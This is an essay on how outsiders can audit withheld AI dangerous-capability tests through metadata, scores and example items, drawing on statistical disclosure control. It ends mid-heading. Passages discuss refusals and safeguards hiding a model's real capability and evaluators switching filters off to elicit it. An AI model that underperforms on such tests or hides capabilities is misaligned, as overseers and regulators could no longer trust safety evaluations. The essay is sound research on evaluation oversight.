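# Auditing withheld tests of dangerous AI capabilities through metadata, summary statistics and synthetic examples

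## What is withheld and what is published instead

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do or explain things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release and publish the results, but they often withhold the questions because some questions and answers are themselves hazardous. Outsiders then have to judge the test from a description of it, some scores, and perhaps a sample question with the dangerous words removed. Statistical agencies have faced a related problem for decades, because they publish figures about people whose individual records they may not show. Their experience is relevant to how much outsiders can check using such substitutes, and how much of the withheld material the substitutes reveal.

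### The tests and where the results go

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sorted tests of biological capabilities by method. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded by software. In a red-team exercise, experts probe the model interactively, often by acting out an attack. In a controlled study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well others do it with ordinary tools such as internet search. Secrecy affects benchmarks most, because they consist of little besides their questions or tasks. Each question or task, together with its answer or grading rule, is called an item. A withheld evaluation is one whose results are public but whose items are not.

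OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a typical case. OpenAI uses four benchmarks to help decide whether a model could meaningfully assist a novice in creating a known biological threat, a level it calls High. One of them is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, built with Gryphon Scientific, about know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. The threshold is an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also reports a score of 90% that counts every refusal as a success. With this adjustment, OpenAI found Astra above the threshold on three of the four benchmarks, instead of two, and it treats the model as High. The card does not disclose which questions Astra refused or how hard they were.

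Developers publish results like these in model reports, which describe a model's tests and risks and are usually called "system cards" or "model cards". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that developers cite the results to support important claims about a model's level of risk. The tests are also a key part of companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

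Developers use the results of these tests to decide on release and safeguards. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Partly on that evidence, the company treats the model as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applies protections that include real-time classifiers and controls on who may bypass them. Earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had decided against general release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Developers sometimes make such judgements in a hurry. *What do model reports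 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points to significant time constraints on testing before release, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

### Why the items stay hidden

Developers withhold biology tests mainly because of information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a capable person could work out. Both the question and the answer in a test item may contain either kind.

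Bostrom also described the attention hazard, which is harder to guard against because it can arise even when every fact involved is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among countless possible methods, and drawing attention to the most potent ones shortens the search. A list of the topics that a developer's biosecurity experts thought worth testing could do this even without the answers. However, Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

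Organizations also withhold tests for reasons unrelated to weapons, one of which is that good items are expensive to produce. For a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write out 52 procedures they had used and compose three questions on each. It then had independent experts review the questions and recruited 12 more PhD experts to take the test. An organization that has paid for such work may not want to give it away, and a firm that sells testing may have little else to sell. Concerns about ownership can also prevent a test from being run. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts from Claude Fable 5 because anyone who uses the model must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

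Publishing test items also risks contamination. Developers train models on internet text, so a published item may well end up in the training data, and a later model may reproduce the answer without having the skill. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and further work showing that scores become more inflated as the amount of contamination and the size of the model increase. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that widely used public coding test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one. In a dangerous capability evaluation, contamination raises the score, so the error is toward a false alarm. This is safer than missing a dangerous capability, but the test is no longer informative if it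 raises an alarm for every new model.

Fear of contamination leads evaluators to hide test items from developers as well as from the public. As Trask and colleagues explain, an outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface hands over the prompts in plain text and has to trust the developer's contracts and promises not to log them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but developers guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at least as closely as evaluators guard their test items. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

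Contamination is a reason to withhold a test only while the test is in use, but any hazard in the questions remains after the test is retired. OpenAI calls the Gryphon questions uncontaminated because it created them in-house with its partner and never published them. It is now considering retiring the set because the test may no longer distinguish one recent model from the next.

### Three kinds of stand-in

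Imagine that a baking school sets a secret exam. Metadata are facts about the items, such as that there are 200 multiple-choice questions, that professional bakers wrote them, and that a third are about sourdough. A summary statistic is a number computed over many items or records, such as a candidate's score of 71%, compared with an average of 64% for working bakers. An example item shows the reader something close to a question on the exam. It could be a redacted item, which is a real question with parts removed: "A loaf with [ingredient removed] came out dense after [time removed] in the oven. Which of these four changes would fix it?" It could also be a synthetic item, which is a made-up question in the same style, or a proxy item, which is a question on a related subject. The school might use a question about brewing beer as a proxy, assuming that people who understand yeast in one setting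 understand it in the other.

Published tests combine metadata, summary statistics and examples in different ways. OpenAI's card gives metadata and summary statistics for the Gryphon set. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, publishes two paired example evaluations, each with its task prompt and descriptive metadata, and restricts access to the full set of 107.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, calls for a much fuller release that includes the content of every item, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score for each response. It argues that many faults in a test can't be seen from the total score. For example, newer models score markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, an earlier and supposedly easier benchmark, but nobody can tell from the totals alone how much of the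 rise is real ability and how much is due to leaked questions or a test that has become too easy. The paper asks for release only where it is legally and ethically feasible. Hazardous items fall under that exception, so the evaluations on the most dangerous subjects are also the ones outsiders are least able to examine item by item.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum on March 18, 2025, gives guidance on how much to release about tests in biology. It draws on discussions among experts and the Forum's member firms, and sorts eighteen categories of information by who should see them. The approach is precautionary, with information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

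| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that may change tier with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; results on public benchmarks; study limitations | Models tested; task examples; analysis methodology; key high-level findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | In-depth evaluation methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation of results; high-level model enhancements |
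| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The public would thus learn what kind of test the developer ran, in which field of biology, how accurate the models were and what general level of risk the developer saw before and after safeguards. For benchmarks, the Frontier Model Forum also advises including one example question, with potentially hazardous details, such as the specific virus, redacted. Examples that redaction cannot make safe belong in the other tiers. The Forum does not say how to choose the question. One question from the 322-question virology benchmark that OpenAI ran on Astra would show readers the format but little about the other 321 questions.

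Trusted networks would see full threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how), sensitive methods and the detailed interpretation of results. They would also learn how testers enhanced the model, for instance by further training. Many experts wanted to make that information public, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus and suggests that developers might publish rough measures instead, such as the hours they spent. The guidance would keep the test items themselves from the public, but it is unclear about whether trusted networks would see them. It places private datasets in the third tier, yet the second tier's in-depth methods may include "datasets with hazardous knowledge", and according to a footnote, sharing private datasets within trusted networks can have value.

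How widely information should be shared can depend on the test result in eight of the eighteen categories. Developers should normally name the models they tested, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against it if the results show that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A headline finding that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish. Details of a weakness may circulate more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as twelve months. Each of these rules is sensible on its own, but together they mean that developers publish less when the results are bad. A reader who knows this can take a thin report as a hint of bad results, which is close to the problem Bostrom saw in conspicuous secrecy.

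Some experts want developers to disclose more in every category when they make what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "inability safety claim", a claim that a model lacks a certain capability. They argue that describing the test has less potential for harm once the evaluator has checked that the capability is absent, and that outsiders need the detail to review the claim. If the model has instead crossed a danger threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The need for outside review seems the stronger reason for openness. The other reason assumes that the test was good enough to show the capability is absent, which is what a skeptical outsider would want to check. A test question with a dangerous answer is also no safer to publish when the model gets it wrong.

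One model report can contain claims of both kinds. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but concludes that it is below the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human intervention. The second conclusion draws on four benchmarks, including three new ones that use unpublished experimental data from scientific collaborators. According to the experts' argument, OpenAI should describe those tests most fully.

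The Frontier Model Forum called its tiers preliminary and said it aimed to refine them. As of September 10, 2026, its *Publications* page listed the March 2025 brief but no revision, although the Forum had issued newer briefs on related subjects, including incident reporting and AI agents that use biological tools.

### An older version of the problem

Statistical agencies have long published numbers about records they may not show. A census office promises people, usually with legal backing, that outsiders will not learn their individual answers, and then it publishes tables. A careless table can break that promise. If a village has one dentist, a table of average income by village and occupation reveals the dentist's income. Agencies use methods called disclosure control to publish data without exposing the people in it. They merge small groups, leave cells blank, round or slightly alter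 figures, and sometimes release artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. Some agencies now also use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what they publish. The comparison with withheld evaluations is imperfect, because an agency mostly wants to stop readers from connecting a record to a person, while a developer with a hazardous test item wants to stop them from learning what the item contains.

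## What an outside audit has to establish

A developer that cites a test as evidence of how dangerous a model is makes several claims, and any of them can be false even if the others are true. The test items have to be relevant to the stated threat and hard enough for the scores to be informative. The answer key has to be correct. The developer has to have tested the model at its full capability, computed the scores as described and published an accurate account of the test. Even then, the conclusion may not follow from the scores. An outsider needs different evidence for each claim, and careful reading is enough to check only a few of them.

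### What an outsider needs for each claim

To judge whether test items bear on a threat, an outsider needs to know what the threat is and what the items require, and a topic label is seldom enough. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how technical the answers had to be. Sometimes the developer also doubts a test's relevance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to pass gene-synthesis companies' screening. The company is increasingly concerned that the results are a poor guide to whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

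How hard a test needs to be depends on what the developer wants to show. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the skill, but failing a very hard test proves little. Passing is good evidence of the skill only if the test is hard. Scores from human test-takers help an outsider judge how hard a test is, if the developer also reports who those people were, how long they had, which tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try.

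The answer format matters too. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI said that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to pick every correct answer. On that version, which had a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

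Checking an answer key properly requires a specialist to work through the items and the key. An outsider who can't do this can still ask who wrote the key, whether other experts reviewed it and how often graders agreed. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology benchmarks have leveled off well below 100%, partly because of errors in the benchmarks. Grading software has other problems, such as favoring answers from models in its own family. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring in the DNA test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work.

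Testing a model at full strength depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time and repeated attempts to get its best performance. An outsider needs to know what the developer tried, which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active. A test of an earlier version may understate what the released model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, Anthropic ran its final rounds of tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

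With safeguards on, a model may refuse to answer a question even though it knows the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies reported results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. They then tested four models on chemistry questions mild enough to avoid triggering refusals, and on the same questions rewritten as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the mild questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, though they knew less chemistry. An auditor would therefore need both the knowledge and the compliance results to distinguish o1 from all three of the other models.

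Turning the safeguards off does not always show a model's full capability. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

To check the arithmetic, an outsider needs the number of items and runs, the scoring rule and the treatment of refusals. Recomputing a score requires the model's response and grade on every item. Small changes in procedure can alter a ranking. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's virology test until the company recently updated the test's software. Mythos 5 now leads by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems reasonable for gaps this small. Readers can judge for themselves because the company published both sets of scores.

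Outsiders normally don't have the records they would need to check whether a published account fits the real test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model and left out the results, and whether legal or strategic constraints limited what it published. Accounts can also change. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publication to clarify how some of its alignment tests related to the model's training, including which tests it had built after training.

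Finally, to judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from the results, an outsider needs to know which results would have changed it. Ideally, the developer decides this before running the test, since it is easy to find reasons afterward why a high score is not alarming.

### Reading, replicating and verifying

People use "audit" for at least three activities that give different kinds of assurance. One is reading a report critically. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) does this for Anthropic's judgment on chemical and biological risks, using only public evidence. A careful reader can find gaps and sometimes contradictions. For example, Anthropic's summary of findings for Mythos 5.1 says that all the evaluations in that section were run on the final snapshot of the model. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several scores come from an earlier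 snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals lowered the results on some tests. The more detailed account is probably correct, but readers cannot confirm that from the text.

Replication means running the test again and getting the same result. Outsiders can rarely do this with a withheld evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not be enough, since the items, the model version or the supporting software may be private. More often, outsiders run their own tests on the same model. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with biological content filtering turned off. The model exceeded all the expert human scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. It also did well on longer tasks, although those results were less conclusive. These results are good evidence about GPT-5.5, but they do not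 show whether OpenAI ran its own tests as described.

To verify that a reported test took place as described, an auditor needs access to what the developer withheld. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, received unpublished material about Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, and removed the objection from the updated version of its review. Readers could not have detected the error from the public report, and running more tests on the model would not have exposed it.

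Developers can also give outside evaluators part of this information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure about a company's internal tests. At the minimal level, the company makes assertions about its tests, including any conflicting results. At the substantial level, it adds its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the comprehensive level, it provides full internal reports and transcripts of red-team exercises. The first two levels mostly give an evaluator more claims to read critically, while the third adds records to compare with the published account.

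### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 to set out what a model report should contain so that outsiders can judge its tests. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability each test addresses; scores that would indicate danger or its absence; an example item and answer |
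| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of items; origin of the answer key; details of the human graders or grading software |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; methods used to bring out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Main scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, with who took the test and how; otherwise, the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
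| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions; evidence that would have changed them; forecasts; time for review; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with human graders does not also have to meet the criteria for grading software.

The standard is based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. Three lead authors independently extended the checklist, then merged their drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people tested a late draft on two recent model reports to see whether different graders would reach similar results, and the team clarified the wording in response.

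Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report earns 1 point for meeting both, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum and 0 otherwise. One criterion, for instance, covers the number of runs and margins of error. Its minimum is a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues use half points to recognize good-faith effort, but they consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The developer can leave out sensitive details without penalty if an independent party has seen them and attests to them.

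The standard's rule on example items is among the most relevant to withheld evaluations. At a minimum, the developer must show one item with a sample answer, though it may redact major parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, it must also state whether the item is representative of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat, and explain any differences. In the standard's invented illustration, the developer notes that the item is at the 54th percentile of difficulty and demands a typical level of technical detail. This requirement is sensible, because a developer could otherwise choose an unusually easy or harmless item and mislead readers about the rest. But the developer both picks the item and vouches for it, and readers who see no other items can't check the percentile.

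STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A badly designed evaluation could earn full marks if the developer described it thoroughly enough for readers to see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Graders may also fail to notice when a developer departs from the recommended way of running a benchmark and does not mention it.

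### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The three graders, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Righetti, all helped write the standard. Two of them assessed most of the tests independently, and the group then settled disagreements. Only one grader initially assessed the Gemini report.

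The published counts include every criterion that a report met at least partly, so a half point counts the same as a full one.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a subset of LAB-Bench | 11 | 23 |
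| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 | 19 |

These are low marks for reports that Reed and colleagues chose partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little to grade. Developers could evidently have published much of the missing information, because another developer had done so. When the graders took the best example of each criterion from the three reports, they found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly satisfied, including eight fully.

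No report met the other seven. None gave an example question from any of its chemical or biological benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security worries may explain the lack of examples, and that elicitation details may be commercially valuable. They accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole rather than commit to fixed thresholds, but they would still like it to publish in advance what kinds of results would raise its estimate of the risk. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

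### Do the results support the conclusions?

A report could satisfy most of STREAM and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that companies usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. He noted that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and that OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining what result would have shown that it could give such help. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and the company again did not state what score would have indicated danger.

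Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison did not obviously favor the experts, since on one test they had faced a harder format than the model. But it raises the question that Stein-Perlman thought the company should have answered.

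Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, and he gave examples that he called cherry-picked. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one version of Claude, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic had cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed that Meta's model was not dangerous, but he argued that Meta's tests could not support that conclusion.

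One reader replied that high thresholds are defensible, because models that do well on benchmarks may lack the long-term memory and continual learning that real work requires. This is reasonable, but the companies would need to argue it in their reports. Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect what companies did, though Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is a significant counterexample.

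By late August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had come to accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and now argued that safeguards kept the risk down. A developer that makes this argument no longer needs a benchmark to show that its model is harmless, but it does need evidence that its safeguards work.

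The 2026 reports answer part of the original criticism. OpenAI publishes an expert threshold for its Gryphon questions, and Anthropic publishes the score it considers notable on each automated test for known weapons. On the virology test, that score is the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model crosses CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. Its decision to treat the model as if it does is therefore cautious and consistent with the published scores.

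The same difficulty arises at Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. In its card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. This is more explanation than Stein-Perlman found in 2025, and Anthropic also published the scale experts used to rate the model's help, from 0 (nothing useful) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

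*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and three chemists disagreed so widely that one more opinion could change the results considerably. On an automated task of designing RNA sequences, the review estimates that people had two to ten times the resources Anthropic allowed the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic also had not disclosed any outside assessment of its chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to assess for other risks.

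METR reached a similar verdict on the February 2026 risk report, concluding that Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose for Opus 4.6 soon replacing an entry-level researcher was "<50%", which could mean 1% or 49%. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore still applied, at least to that report.

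Stand-ins for the hidden items can help with some parts of an audit much more than others.

| Claim | Stand-in that might bear on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The items bear on the stated threat | Metadata on topics and task types; example items | Whether the other items are similar |
| The items are hard enough | Expert and novice scores; example items with their difficulty | Whether the people tested were suitable and tried hard |
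| The answer key is right | Metadata on who wrote and checked it; rates of agreement between graders | Errors that the writers and checkers share |
| The model was tested at full strength | Scores with and without safeguards, and with more tools or attempts | Whether better elicitation would raise the score |
| The scores were computed as described | Number of items and scoring rule; scores by run, with margins of error | Mistakes in grading individual responses |
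| The published account fits the real test | None on its own; an attestation may help | Anything the independent party did not see |
| The conclusion follows from the scores | Scores set beside thresholds fixed in advance | Whether the thresholds match real-world danger |

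## What counts as a leak

Anything a developer publishes to help outsiders check a hidden test also reveals something about that test. A leak is a release from which a reader can learn hazardous content that the developer meant to keep hidden. This definition is hard to apply because a reader may learn the content from one item or from a pattern across many, and may have known most of it already. Statisticians draw similar distinctions for records about people.

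### Kinds of disclosure

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for national statistical offices, explains the main kinds of disclosure with small tables. One table counts 70 people in an area by sex and marital status, and only one is a single woman. A neighbor who knows her can tell which cell she is in. Connecting a record to a person like this is called identity disclosure. It does little harm by itself, since the neighbor already knew her sex and marital status. But a second table adds working hours, which shows the neighbor that she works 15 hours a week or less. Learning a new fact about someone from the data is called attribute disclosure.

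Attribute disclosure is possible even when nobody stands out. In another of the handbook's tables, all six married people in an area work full time, so a reader learns any married person's working hours without finding their record. Hundepool and colleagues call this group attribute disclosure and consider it a much neglected threat. Readers can also combine tables that look safe separately. If one table shows six men working under 20 hours a week and another shows seven working under 25, a reader can subtract to find that one man works between 20 and 24 hours.

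Membership disclosure occurs when a reader learns that a person's record is in the data. This reveals little in a census, which includes nearly everyone, but a great deal in a survey of people with a rare disease. Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data*, point out that anyone who finds a patient in such data also learns her diagnosis. The reader need not be certain. According to Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a disclosure has occurred if a release raises a reader's estimate that someone is in the data from 50% to 90%, even if the person is not in it.

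In inferential disclosure, a reader uses a general pattern to work out something about a person. If published figures show that income closely follows house prices, anyone who looks up what a neighbor paid for a house can estimate the neighbor's income. Hundepool and colleagues explain that statistical offices generally do not try to prevent this, because people use statistics precisely to draw such inferences and because a general pattern is often a poor guide to one individual.

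### Breaches and findings

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the much stricter standard that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. As Garfinkel and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful release can meet this standard, because some piece of outside knowledge would always expose someone when combined with the release.

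Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, use the example of a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. Anyone who knows the result can infer that a chain smoker born after 1972 has a raised risk of cancer. The smoker may dislike this, especially if their insurance premiums go up, but the study never used their data. Kifer and colleagues therefore count an inference as a breach only if the person's own data caused it. This restriction lets them describe identity, attribute and inferential disclosure with one mathematical formula. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) also gives a practical reason for it, since blocking every inference from general patterns would prevent most science.

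Differential privacy makes this distinction measurable. Suppose an agency wants to publish the number of 52-year-old women in a town, which is 523 with Jessie's record and 522 if someone else's record replaces hers. How much the figure 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows, and experts rarely agree on what to assume about that. The agency can avoid making this assumption by adding random noise, so that either data set could produce either figure, and limiting how much more likely any figure is with one data set than with the other.

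Formally, a randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the agency chooses. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually more noise. A common, looser version adds a small constant to the right-hand side.

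Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, show how ε limits a snooper's ability to tell whether a person is in the data. Suppose the snooper's test wrongly reports an absent person as present 5% of the time. If ε is 0.5, the test can detect a person who is present at most e^0.5 × 5%, or about 8%, of the time. If ε is 1, the limit is about 14%. If ε is 3, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Each new release from the same data adds its own ε to the total, so an agency has to treat ε as a budget. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, surveyed 13 privacy experts over three rounds, and the panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero.

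The limit is weaker for groups, because ε is multiplied by the number of records that change together. With an ε of 0.1, the snooper's 5% test can detect one record at most 5.5% of the time. If ten records all carry the same secret, their combined ε is 1 and the limit rises to 14%. With thirty, the combined ε is 3 and there is again no limit. The 2020 guidelines by Kifer and colleagues therefore warn that differential privacy does not necessarily hide secrets embedded in many people's data. Their examples are a genome, which contains information about close relatives, and a link that many members of a social group have shared.

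Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) measures how far a release can shift a reader's beliefs about one person. ε sets the maximum shift when people's data are independent, but a reader may learn more when records are related. Some critics concluded that differential privacy assumes unrelated records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) replies that this criticism relies on a different idea of privacy, roughly that a release should not reduce anyone's uncertainty about a sensitive fact. The reply is persuasive for people's records, but a developer with hazardous test items does want readers to remain uncertain about sensitive facts, and it hardly matters which item reveals them.

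### Do hidden items resemble respondents?

Agencies publish useful statistics while protecting respondents, the people whose answers they hold. Hidden test items, like respondents' answers, are confidential records in a data set, so the agencies' methods should protect them too.

The claim about agencies is broadly true. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have successfully deployed differential privacy, although a lack of standards can make it difficult to use effectively. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau strengthened its protections after it reconstructed individual records from its own 2010 tables, which relied on older methods. Protection also reduces accuracy. In 2023, Garfinkel and colleagues judged that differential privacy could not yet produce artificial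 records that preserve the relationships among more than a few variables. The Bureau had by then delayed using it for the American Community Survey.

However, agencies protect only part of what their data contain. US law defines a statistical purpose as describing or analyzing the characteristics of groups without identifying the individuals in them. An agency exists to publish these group characteristics, and it tries to keep them accurate while hiding each person's contribution.

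The resemblance between items and respondents is weaker, because a hazardous item is dangerous whoever wrote it, while the fact that some unnamed person is 47 and divorced harms nobody. The statistical definitions can still be applied to items, but the equivalents in the last column below are derived from those definitions, not taken from the statistical literature.

| Kind of disclosure | What a reader learns about respondents | Nearest equivalent for hidden items |
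|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which record belongs to a named person | Which item a published result refers to |
| Attribute | A fact about one person | Part of one item's content, such as its answer |
| Group attribute | A fact about everyone in a group | A fact that every item on a topic relies on |
| Membership | That a person is in the data | That the test covers a particular question or method |
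| Inferential | A likely fact about a person, from general patterns | Likely hazardous content, from patterns in topics or scores |

Identity disclosure is nearly harmless for test items, though statistical agencies work hard to prevent it in their data. Membership disclosure may be worse for test items than for people in a census, because experts choose the items deliberately, and revealing their choices can draw attention to dangerous ideas, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

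#### One record or a shared fact

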